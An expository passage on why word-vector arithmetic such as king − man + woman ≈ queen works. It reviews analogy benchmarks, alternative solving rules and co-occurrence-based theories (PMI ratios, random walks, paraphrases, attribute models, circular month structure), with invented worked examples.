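No word has exactly this vector. The closest is "queen", with a cosine of 0.94, followed by "princess" (0.89), "crown" (0.78) and "prince" (0.67). The method never returns any of the three words in the question.

The example also shows that the offsets of the arithmetic account distinguish relations that the cosines of the proximity account do not. The cosine is 0.54 between "king" and "queen", 0.60 between "man" and "woman", and 0.68 between "man" and "king". All three pairs are moderately similar, but we cannot tell from the cosines that the first two differ in gender and the third in rank. The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, −8, 0), and the offset from "king" to "queen" is (−3, −8, 1), which points in almost the same direction. The offset from "man" to "king" is (−4, 0, 6), which is at right angles to the offset from "man" to "woman".

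An offset has as many numbers as the vectors, so "king" can differ from "queen" in one direction, from "kings" in another and from "prince" in a third. The account also makes the risky prediction that adding an offset measured on one pair to the vector for an unrelated word should lead to that word's correct counterpart.

### The 2013 tests

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested this prediction on 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "year is to years as law is to ?". An answer counted only if it was the right word out of a vocabulary of 82,000. With their best vectors, they answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, including 62% of the verb questions but only 24% of the adjective questions. With LSA vectors from the same text, they answered at most 16.5% correctly.

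They also tested the vectors on relations of meaning, using a collection from a 2012 competition in which programs ranked word pairs by how well they fit a relation. The vectors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with human rankings, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. Both numbers are low, but nobody had trained the vectors for this task.

The larger and better-known test, often called the Google analogies, comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). It has 19,544 questions of 14 kinds. Five kinds are about meaning: capitals of well-known countries, capitals of all countries, currencies, the states that US cities are in, and male and female words like "brother" and "sister". The other nine are mostly about word forms, including comparatives, past tenses, plurals and adverbs.

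Trained on the same 320 million words of text, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of the others, while the older neural network answered 9% and 36%. The highest overall score was 65.6%, from skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers trained on six billion words of news.

Good results required both long vectors and plenty of text. In tests of word2vec's other method, which predicts a word from its context, vectors of 50 numbers trained on 24 million words scored 13.4%. Lengthening the vectors to 600 numbers raised the score to 24.0%, while keeping them at 50 but training on 783 million words raised it to 23.2%. Doing both raised it to 50.4%. This is consistent with many relations corresponding to weak patterns in the counts, which short vectors leave out and which are hard to measure in a small corpus.

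Mikolov and colleagues also reported some less exact answers. Given "Japan" and "sushi", the vectors produced "bratwurst" for Germany, "tapas" for France and "pizza" for the USA. Given "copper" and "Cu", they produced "Zn" for zinc and "Au" for gold, but "plutonium" for uranium.

The test is less varied than its number of questions suggests, because Mikolov and colleagues made the questions by combining pairs from short lists. *SubGram* (2018) counts only 313 different pairs behind the 10,675 questions about word forms. Over half of the questions about meaning involve capitals, and about 85% involve either capitals or US cities, so a high score on that part mostly shows that the vectors encode geographic relations.

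### Three similarities in one sum

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the offset method is equivalent to comparing similarities between words. The derivation assumes that all word vectors have length 1, as they did in Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's experiments. The cosine of a candidate x with the calculated point is then

x · (a\* − a + b) / |a\* − a + b|

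The bottom of the fraction is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. The top can be multiplied out:

x · a\* − x · a + x · b = cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

The last step works because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine. The method therefore picks the word that is most similar to "woman" and "king" and least similar to "man". Dividing the invented vectors by 9 gives them length 1, and the sums then match the cosines above:

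| Candidate | Similarity to "woman" | minus "man" | plus "king" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| princess | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| crown | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| prince | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

This makes the success of the arithmetic less mysterious, but the offset still matters. The first two terms together are x · (woman − man), which measures how far a candidate lies in the direction from "man" to "woman". The method searches for a word that is both close to "king" and far in that direction. "Prince" is the closest word to "king", but it lies on the "man" side.

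If two offsets match exactly, the right answer has a cosine of 1 with the predicted vector, so the method always finds it. But a right answer doesn't show that the offsets match, because a word may be chosen mainly for being close to "king". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) therefore proposed baselines that ignore the offset.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that uses only the direction of the offsets. It picks the word x for which x − b points most nearly the same way as a\* − a, however far x is from b. With word2vec vectors, this lowered the score on the Google analogies from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that for "man is to woman as king is to ?", the rule is likely to find something female, but not necessarily anything royal. On the 2012 competition's task, where the candidates are already related to each other, the rule raised the score from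 38.5% to 44.8%. Direction therefore carries information about relations, but not enough to find one word in a whole vocabulary.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In a sum, one large similarity can drown out two small ones. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", which the offset method answers with "Mosul", another Iraqi city. They propose multiplying and dividing the similarities instead:

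cos(x, a\*) × cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Cosines can be negative in word2vec, so there they first replace each cosine c with (c + 1)/2. With vectors of positive PMI, the similarities are:

| Candidate | England | London | Baghdad | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

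"Iraq" is more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is, because Iraq and England are both countries, but only by 0.018. "Mosul" is more similar to "Baghdad" than "Iraq" is by 0.038, so "Mosul" has the higher sum. With multiplication, the ratios matter instead of the differences. "Iraq" is 1.6 times as similar to "England" as "Mosul" is, while "Mosul" is only 1.2 times as similar to "Baghdad" as "Iraq" is, so "Iraq" has the higher product.

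This change made the most difference to plain count vectors. Levy and Goldberg built these from positive PMI, using two words on either side and no compression, and compared them with word2vec vectors from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia:

| Vectors | Rule | 2013 grammar questions | Google analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | adding | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| word2vec | multiplying | 59.1% | 66.7% |
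| counts | adding | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| counts | multiplying | 56.8% | 68.2% |

With the better rule, counts do about as well as word2vec. Levy and Goldberg conclude that training preserves patterns already in the table rather than discovering the relations. This strengthens the arithmetic account in one respect, since the relations cannot be a quirk of neural networks. Levy and Goldberg could also inspect the patterns, because each column of a count table stands for a known context. "Woman" and "queen" both have high values in the columns for "she", "her" and many women's names, and "Berlin" and "Canberra" both have high values in the column for "embassy".

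Count vectors got 99% of the well-known capitals right and word2vec got 91%, but word2vec was better at male and female words (76% against 60%) and past tenses (66% against 49%). Neither reached 15% on currencies.

Many of the errors came from hubs, words returned as the answer to many different questions. Word2vec wrongly returned "Fresno" for 82 questions about cities and states, and the count vectors wrongly returned "who" for 138 questions about past tenses. Wrong answers that turned up at least ten times for the same relation made up 39% of word2vec's errors and 49% of the count vectors'.

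### Which relations work

In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a broader test to find out how far the method extends. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 99,200 questions about 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each relation. Ten relations are inflections, like "follow" and "followed", and ten form new words, like "able" and "unable". Another ten are thesaurus relations, such as synonyms, opposites, and wholes and their parts. The last ten are facts about the world, such as capitals, the young of animals and the colours of things.

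GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google analogies scored only 28.5% on BATS, even though BATS accepts several answers to some questions. Gladkova and colleagues also tested compressed count vectors, which averaged 22.1%. The count vectors got 77% of capitals and 71% of regular plurals right, but only 25% of male and female pairs like "actor" and "actress". They got 2% of pairs like "bake" and "baker", and none of the pairs of animals and their homes, such as "fox" and "den". A typical mistake was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to ?" with "potatoes".

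Gladkova and colleagues tried windows of two to eight words, but changing the size did not fix the poor results on the weak relations. Windows of two to four words were generally best for relations of both meaning and grammar.

Some of the failures are unavoidable if a relation has to be a constant offset. In the language questions, Bolivia and Peru both pair with "Spanish", so if the same offset led from each country to its language, the two countries would need identical vectors. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) makes the same point about words with several correct answers, because those answers would need identical vectors. If "sofa" is to "couch" as "couch" is to "sofa", the offset between synonyms has to equal its own negative, so it can only be zero. Opposites such as "up" and "down" are symmetric in the same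 way. Capitals and plurals are much better suited to offsets, because they run in one direction and usually pair each word with just one other.

That does not explain every failure. "Bake" and "baker" also form a one-way pair, yet the compressed counts almost never solved such questions.

### Learning a relation from many pairs

A single pair of words is a poor guide to a relation because the words also differ in other ways. "Queen" is the name of a rock band, for instance, so it occurs in many contexts where "king" does not. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that averaging the offsets of ten pairs improved their best scores by about ten percentage points. If each offset is the sum of a shared part and a random deviation, averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the deviation by the square root of the number of pairs. With 48 pairs, the deviation would be about a seventh as large.

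Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tested this on BATS, holding out two of the 50 pairs at a time and averaging the rest. They also introduced a method called LRCos, which uses no offsets. It trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word that the answer should be, such as a capital city, and multiplies the resulting probability by the candidate's cosine with b. For France, it looks for a word that is probably a capital and is also close to "France". These are the results for skip-gram vectors:

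| Relations in BATS | One offset | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Facts about the world | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Forming new words | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Thesaurus relations | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The gains from averaging support the arithmetic account, since they suggest that the offsets of many relations have a shared part. But most of the errors remain. Averaging removes the peculiarities of the example pairs but can't correct for those of the pair being tested. If the offset from "bake" to "baker" is unusual, adding even a perfect average to "bake" will still miss "baker".

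The LRCos results show that vectors can contain information about a relation even when the offset method scores low on it. With the same vectors, the score for word formation rises from 11% with offsets to 46% with LRCos. Thesaurus relations improve much less, and Drozd and colleagues suggest this is because the answers to these questions do not form a coherent class. The synonyms in BATS, for example, include nouns, verbs and adjectives.

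LRCos still relies on directions, because its classifier separates the answers from other words with a flat boundary. The 2020 work on separating hyperplanes is based on a similar assumption, that such a boundary separates the two groups of words in a relation, such as countries and capitals. This is a weaker claim than the original one, because every capital can lie on the same side of a boundary even if the steps from countries to their capitals differ in length and direction.

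## Why co-occurrence statistics can make offsets parallel

An analogy involves four words, but word2vec learns from pairs, so no training step compares the offset from "king" to "queen" with the offset from "man" to "woman". Most explanations of why the two offsets are similar start from the same property of the co-occurrence counts.

### From equal ratios to equal offsets

Let p(x | king) be the probability that a word near "king" is x. The ratio condition is that, for every context word x,

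p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe with this idea in mind. In the examples Lee (2015) gives in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, both ratios are about 1 for words like "sleep", "the" and "food", which have little to do with gender. They differ from 1 for "he", "she", "dress", "Henry" and "Elizabeth". The condition can only be approximate, since "Elizabeth" probably has a much stronger association with "queen" relative to "king" than with "woman" relative to "man".

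Suppose that, out of 10,000 words near each of the four, these three occur the following number of times (the numbers are invented):

| | he | throne | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 80 | 1 | 8 |
| woman | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| king | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| queen | 15 | 40 | 4 |

"He" is four times as common near "man" as near "woman", and four times as common near "king" as near "queen". The other ratios are all 1, so the condition holds. The raw counts don't give matching offsets, because 80 − 20 is 60 but 60 − 15 is 45. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, and in base 2 both differences are 2.

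PMI(w, x) equals log p(x | w) − log p(x). The second term is the same for all four words, so it disappears when one row of the PMI table is subtracted from another:

row(king) − row(queen) ≈ row(man) − row(woman)

The four rows therefore form a parallelogram in a space with one dimension for each context word. Short vectors inherit it if each is a linear function of its word's row. Let A be the table of numbers that turns rows into vectors. Then

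king − queen = A (row(king) − row(queen)) ≈ A (row(man) − row(woman)) = man − woman

The same linear step gives words with similar rows nearby vectors, so one mechanism can explain both clusters and vector arithmetic. Two words need similar rows to be neighbours, but for two offsets to match, the difference between one pair of rows must be close to the difference between the other pair in almost every column, or at least in the combinations of columns that compression keeps.

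The step from rows to vectors is exactly linear in Karkada and colleagues' simplified model, although the rows contain target-matrix values instead of PMI. The step is not linear in word2vec, but Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, assume that word2vec preserves sums and differences of rows well enough.

The argument also works in reverse. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, consider word2vec vectors that fit PMI perfectly. The two ratios for a context word x are then equal exactly when

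c · [(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0

where c is the context vector of x. If the context vectors cover all the dimensions of the space, only a vector of zeros has a zero product with every one of them. Equal ratios for all context words therefore mean equal offsets, and equal offsets mean equal ratios.

This proof leaves open how well real text satisfies the condition and how many dimensions the vectors need. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) raise both questions in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, and also ask whether some analogies emerge before others. The proof also does not explain why language should satisfy the condition at all, a question they address by modeling words as bundles of attributes.

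### A random walk through topics

In practice, word vectors have too few dimensions to fit PMI exactly. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, point out that the errors seem to be larger than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the best wrong one. The errors could make the arithmetic fail even if the ratio condition held. Their theory is meant to explain why this doesn't happen.

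They model a text as a random walk. At each moment the text has a topic, which is a vector c of length 1, and the probability that the next word is w is

exp(c · w) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(c · w) over the whole vocabulary. A word is more likely if its vector points towards the topic. The topic then moves a small random step, so neighbouring words come from almost the same topic. In the long run, the walk visits all directions equally.

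The crucial assumption is that the word vectors also spread evenly in all directions. Z is then nearly the same for every topic, which makes it possible to average over topics. For vectors of d numbers, the result is

log p(w, w′) ≈ |w + w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |w|² / 2d − log Z

If two word vectors point in similar directions, their sum is long and the words often occur together. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the first formula gives

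PMI(w, w′) ≈ w · w′ / d

Levy and Goldberg had reached a similar formula for word2vec, but only for vectors with no limit on their number of dimensions. Arora and colleagues derive theirs for vectors with few dimensions, though they concede that the error can be about as large as the PMI value.

In Arora and colleagues' theory, vector arithmetic works despite noise because the vectors have few dimensions. An offset of 300 numbers has to fit the log-ratios of many thousands of context words at once, much as a straight line has to fit a cloud of noisy points, so errors that vary randomly from word to word largely cancel. They prefer this to the usual explanation that smaller models generalise better. Training never involves analogies, they argue, so a model with less capacity has no reason to be better at them.

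The assumption of even spread is hard to defend. Arora and colleagues found that their vectors satisfied it fairly well, but David Mimno and Laure Thompson, in a 2017 study cited by Ethayarajh and colleagues, found that word2vec's vectors generally do not. Korchinski and colleagues object that if words varied equally in all d directions, the PMI table would have d identical eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues they measured on Wikipedia cover a broad range. The strongest patterns also have recognisable meanings, which would be surprising if no direction were special. Karkada and colleagues' vectors have patterns of very different strengths and still solve most of the Google analogies, so offsets can match when the spread is uneven.

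*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) adds that the model implies a linear relation between a vector's squared length and the logarithm of the word's frequency, which neither word2vec nor GloVe shows. It also objects that the model gives each word one vector, while word2vec trains two. With one vector per word, the table of dot products cannot have negative eigenvalues, but the PMI table does. This difference matters less for vectors with few dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of their target matrix were not negative, and 200-dimensional vectors use only the 200 largest of these.

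The idea that errors average out may therefore still be partly right, but the proof relies on a condition that trained vectors often fail to meet. The theory also assumes the ratio condition, so it can explain how compression preserves a parallelogram but not how the parallelogram arose in the counts.

### Words as paraphrases of other words

In 2017 Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney tried to derive the arithmetic from paraphrases. In their sense, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words that occur near "king" have the same distribution as the words that occur near "man" and "royal" together. If "queen" paraphrases "woman" and "royal" in the same way, and the vector of a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors of its parts, then

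king − man = royal = queen − woman

To get a simple sum, Gittens and colleagues had to assume that all words are equally common, which they acknowledged is unrealistic. Real word frequencies follow a pattern known as Zipf's law, in which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Allen adds that Gittens and colleagues treat the context words around a word as independent of each other and overlook the effect of word2vec's random pairs. They also choose the word whose distribution is closest to that of the set, but even the closest word may be a poor paraphrase.

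Allen and Hospedales keep the idea of paraphrase but do without equal frequencies. They also don't need a word like "royal" that names the difference. Instead, they ask whether "queen" and "man" together paraphrase "king" and "woman" together. For any context word x, they prove that

PMI(queen, x) = PMI(king, x) − PMI(man, x) + PMI(woman, x) + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is

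log [ p(x | queen, man) / p(x | king, woman) ]

It is zero if x is as likely near "queen" and "man" together as near "king" and "woman" together. The dependence error is D(king, woman) − D(queen, man), where

D(a, b) = log [ p(a, b | x) / (p(a | x) p(b | x)) ] − log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

D measures how much more strongly a and b go together near x than they do in general. Suppose "king" and "woman" are twice as strongly associated near "palace" as they are in general. If the same holds for "queen" and "man", the two D terms cancel. The constant log k in word2vec's version of PMI cancels too, because there are two words on each side.

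The equation is exact for the PMI rows of any four words, but its error terms are large when the words are random. We should therefore not expect perfect parallelograms from real text, and a mismatch between offsets does not necessarily mean the training was bad. Compressing the rows into short vectors can also hide errors, so the offsets of the short vectors may match even when those of the full rows do not.

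Testing the theory is difficult because the errors depend on how often three words occur together, and such counts are very sparse. Allen and Hospedales calculated the errors for one example, using a sample of Wikipedia, and report that the total error was smallest for "queen". This is weak support because the errors add up, by construction, to the gap between the predicted point and a candidate's vector, so the smallest total means only that "queen" was the nearest word.

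Allen and Hospedales also define analogies in terms of paraphrases. "Man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen" if adding and removing the same words turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". If the dependence error is small, near-parallel offsets follow from this definition. But many relations that people would call analogies may not satisfy the definition. In his later thesis, Allen grants that the theory does not explain why the offset method works much better for some kinds of relation than for others, or why the method has to exclude the words in the question. One of those words may be a valid answer, as "doctor" is for "man is to doctor as woman is to ?".

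### A statistic for pairs of words

Ethayarajh and colleagues use only the co-occurrence of two words at a time, which is much easier to measure. Their statistic is co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) p(y | x) ]

It is high when each word is likely to occur near the other. To connect it with distances, they assume that the vectors fit PMI exactly and that each context vector is the word vector multiplied by a constant λ. The usual expansion of a squared distance then gives

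λ |x − y|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

The first two terms depend on how often a word recurs near itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that this probability is the same for every word, which simplifies the equation to

λ |x − y|² = constant − csPMI(x, y)

Two pairs with the same csPMI therefore have offsets of the same length. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" to form a parallelogram, opposite sides must be equal, so "king" and "queen" must have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman". Allen and Hospedales objected that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, and the current version of the theorem also requires the four points to lie in one plane. These conditions are necessary but still not quite sufficient, because even in a plane, equal opposite sides may not be parallel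 if two of them cross.

The theory does make a testable prediction: the offset method should work best for relations whose pairs have similar csPMI values. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked this on the 14 relations in the Google analogies, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. These are six of them:

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
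| Capitals of well-known countries | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95% |
| Plurals | 0.59 | 342.5 | 88% |
| Male and female words | 2.90 | 1,855 | 84% |
| Past tenses | 1.02 | 444 | 65% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 1.99 | 46 | 50% |
| Currencies | 4.01 | 19 | 9% |

Across all 14 relations, variance and accuracy were negatively correlated, as predicted, with a coefficient of −0.70. This result depends heavily on currencies, which have the highest variance and by far the lowest accuracy. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.57. Male and female words are a clear exception, since they have high variance but good accuracy.

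Rarity may explain part of the correlation. A country and its currency seldom occur together, so a few chance co-occurrences can change their csPMI considerably. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec fits PMI less accurately for rare pairs. Rare pairs could therefore have both variable csPMI and poor accuracy, even if csPMI did not help make offsets parallel.

The theory also suggests why analogies work less well for words with several meanings. The analogy "open is to closed as high is to low" makes sense, but all four words have many other uses, which also affect their csPMI values.

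The assumptions are strong. Allen points out that words differ in how likely they are to recur near themselves, and that csPMI has no obvious meaning. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the assumptions as idealisations. For randomly chosen words, how common a word is correlated with how often it occurs near itself at 0.83. The correlation between csPMI and squared distance was weaker, at 0.50.

An experiment that Korchinski and colleagues cite poses a more serious problem for the csPMI explanation. Offsets still matched after the pairs that illustrate a relation, such as "king" with "queen", were removed from the text. If "king" and "queen" never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity and cannot explain the length of the offset. The ratio condition is affected much less, because the removal changes the counts for only a few of the thousands of context words in each row.

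### A shared direction plus noise

None of these theories predicts how closely the offsets of a particular relation will agree. Karkada and colleagues measured this for the relations in the Google analogies, using about 30 word pairs per relation. They treated each offset as the sum of a direction shared by the whole relation (the signal) and a random deviation (the noise).

To separate the two, they take the dot product of every offset with every other and find the eigenvalues of the resulting table. Consider two invented offsets, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their shared part is (3, 0), and they deviate from it by 1 in opposite directions. The table of dot products is

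| | first offset | second offset |
|---|---|---|
| first offset | 10 | 8 |
| second offset | 8 | 10 |

and its eigenvalues are 18, which comes from the shared part, and 2, which comes from the deviations. Karkada and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the largest eigenvalue divided by the average of the nonzero ones, which is 18/10, or 1.8. If the deviations double, the eigenvalues become 18 and 8 and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

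Offsets with nothing in common would produce a broad spread of eigenvalues, whose shape is known from the theory of random tables. The real offsets produced such a spread plus one much larger eigenvalue. In every relation, the average offset accounted for over 90% of that eigenvalue, so what the offsets share is essentially their average. This fits Drozd and colleagues' finding that averaging the offsets of many pairs improves accuracy. Karkada and colleagues adjusted one parameter of the theoretical shape by hand, which makes its match with the real spread less impressive, but the single large eigenvalue does not depend on that adjustment.

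The signal comes mostly from a handful of the target matrix's eigenvectors, none of which corresponds to the relation by itself. For verb forms such as "went" and "going", many of these eigenvectors have to do with history or change over time. The noise is spread over many more eigenvectors, so adding dimensions to the vectors first adds signal and later adds mostly noise. The same happens during training, because the simplified model learns strong patterns before weak ones.

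Relations with a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio also tended to have higher analogy scores, and Karkada and colleagues call the ratio a coarse predictor. Some connection is expected, because they calculate both from the offsets of the same words. Even so, the result implies that the arithmetic account holds to different degrees for different relations, since a relation can have a shared direction that is too weak, compared with the noise, to lead to the right word.

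A good score does not guarantee that the offsets match closely. In vectors with many dimensions, the signal-to-noise ratio falls and the cosine between the predicted point and the right answer drops sharply, yet accuracy often stays high. Karkada and colleagues explain this with the example of Japan + (Paris − France). As the number of dimensions grows, the predicted point gets further from "Tokyo", but all the words move apart and the rival answers get further away too, so "Tokyo" remains the nearest word.

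## Deriving clusters, parallelograms and circles from the same statistics

A third position combines the proximity and arithmetic accounts. It holds that clusters and matching offsets both result from one structure in the co-occurrence statistics and can be calculated from it. Korchinski and colleagues showed how this could work in an idealised language. Their model also offers a reason why text should satisfy the ratio condition, which most explanations of the arithmetic assume.

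### Words as bundles of attributes

The model represents each word as a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is royal, female or plural. The idea comes from psychology, where experimenters have long described words by lists of features. Korchinski and colleagues write each answer as +1 or −1. With d questions, or attributes, there are 2ᵈ possible lists, and they initially assume that the language has a word for each.

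The main assumption is that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently of the others. Two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, multiplied by one factor for each attribute. In the symmetric case, where both answers to a question are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, with s between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

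PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ γₖ aₖ bₖ

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two words' values for attribute k, and γₖ is the attribute's strength, equal to ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. Agreement on attribute k adds γₖ to the PMI, and disagreement subtracts it. The constant is the same for every pair of words, so it cancels when one PMI is subtracted from another.

If each word's vector has one number per attribute, √γ for yes and −√γ for no, then the dot product of any two words' vectors is exactly this sum. Two words that disagree on an attribute are 2√γ apart on it, so the squared distance between them is four times the summed strengths of the attributes on which they differ.

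Take two attributes, royal with a strength of 0.9 and female with a strength of 0.1. Agreeing about royalty then makes two words co-occur 1.72 times as often as they otherwise would, and disagreeing makes it 0.28 times. For gender the factors are only 1.10 and 0.90. The vectors are:

| | royal | female |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.95 | −0.32 |
| woman | −0.95 | 0.32 |
| king | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| queen | 0.95 | 0.32 |

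King − man + woman is (0.95, 0.32), which is exactly the vector for "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram, specifically a long thin rectangle. But "queen" is already the nearest neighbour of "king" before any arithmetic. The squared distance from "king" is 0.4 to "queen", 3.6 to "man" and 4.0 to "woman".

The strengths affect how the words cluster, but not whether the offsets match. If the strengths were swapped, the nearest neighbour of "king" would be "man" and the words would cluster by gender instead of rank, but king − man + woman would still be "queen". The offsets also match exactly even if one answer to a question is rarer than the other.

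### Few patterns for many words

Without the constant, the PMI values in the example are:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| queen | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| man | −0.8 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| woman | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Two eigenvectors account for all sixteen numbers. One gives the royal words a weight of 1 and the others −1, and has an eigenvalue of 3.6. The other gives the female words 1 and the male words −1, and has an eigenvalue of 0.4. In general, the table needs one eigenvector per attribute and at most one more for the constant. With ten attributes, there are 1,024 words and over a million cells, but the table needs at most eleven eigenvectors, so short vectors can hold everything in it.

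If the vectors have too few dimensions, the weakest attributes disappear. With only one number per word, "king" and "queen" would land on the same point, and so would "man" and "woman", which would preserve the clusters but erase the gender relation. This fits the results of Mikolov and colleagues, whose analogy scores rose steeply as they added dimensions.

The model also shows why the logarithm matters. If we compress the plain ratios of actual to chance co-occurrence instead of PMI, the effects of the attributes multiply, which creates further patterns for combinations of attributes. In the example, this adds a third number to each vector, 0.27 for "queen" and "man", whose two answers are the same, and −0.27 for "king" and "woman", whose answers differ. King − man + woman comes to −0.80 on this number, far from the 0.27 for "queen". The cosine between the two gender offsets falls from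 1 to 0.17, and the predicted point is now closer to "king" than to "queen".

Analogies are exact with PMI however strong the attributes are, but with ratios they are nearly exact only if the attributes are all weak and about equally strong, and the vectors have few enough dimensions to leave out combinations of attributes.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues compared the two kinds of table on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google analogies. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking its logarithm, to avoid infinite values. As the model predicts, vectors from the logarithms scored higher than vectors from the ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the vectors got longer. Different relations reached good accuracy at different vector lengths, as expected if their attributes differ in strength. When the strengths vary widely, the model also reproduces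 the broad spread of the Wikipedia eigenvalues.

These are matches in general shape, not precise predictions. Korchinski and colleagues did not identify the attributes in Wikipedia or measure their strengths. In the symmetric model, each attribute has its own eigenvector, whereas Karkada and colleagues found that none of the eigenvectors behind a relation corresponds only to that relation. This discrepancy is less serious because attributes of similar strength can mix in the eigenvectors. The offsets still match as long as every number in a word's vector is a weighted sum of the word's attributes.

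Some of the model's unrealistic features matter little. No language has a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues built a version with 12 attributes, kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, and added random noise to the table. Accuracy was still excellent with vectors of 12 numbers or more. Another version lets attributes take a neutral value, since a word like "gravel" is neither male nor female, and the main patterns hardly change.

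Noise does little harm because it has no pattern that many words share. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, but the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. If an attribute has a strength of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then with 256 words the attribute's eigenvalue is 128 and the largest noise eigenvalue is about 32. With 4,096 words, they are 2,048 and about 128. Lengthening the vectors eventually makes them worse, because once they contain all the attributes, any further numbers are only noise.

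The assumption that attributes are independent is a more serious idealisation. If being royal changes the contexts of women differently from those of men, PMI also contains a pattern specific to the combination, and the offsets no longer match. The association of "Elizabeth" with "queen" is an example. A word with several unrelated meanings, such as "bank", has no single list of attributes. Because independence implies the ratio condition, the model replaces a puzzling fact about ratios with an assumption about words that is easier to understand but holds for only some relations.

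### Months, years and places

Karkada, Korchinski and three colleagues extended the approach to attributes that are not yes-or-no, such as the time of year, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They start from the fact that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January is about as strongly associated with February as July is with August.

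An invented table for the four seasons shows what follows from this:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The strongest eigenvector gives all four seasons the same weight, so it does not separate them. The next two both have an eigenvalue of 3. One contrasts spring with autumn, and the other contrasts summer with winter. Up to a constant factor, these two eigenvectors put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The last eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, contrasts spring and autumn with summer and winter.

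With twelve months the patterns are waves. Two of them, a sine and a cosine, complete one cycle a year and together make a circle. Another two complete two cycles a year, and so on. On Wikipedia the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case, the strength of the waves with n cycles a year is approximately proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the number of half-years over which the association falls by a factor of 2.7. If σ is 1, the yearly waves are almost four times as strong as the half-yearly ones. A plot of the two strongest patterns is therefore a circle. In three dimensions, the half-yearly wave bends it into the shape of a saddle or, as one of the paper's captions has it, a Pringle.

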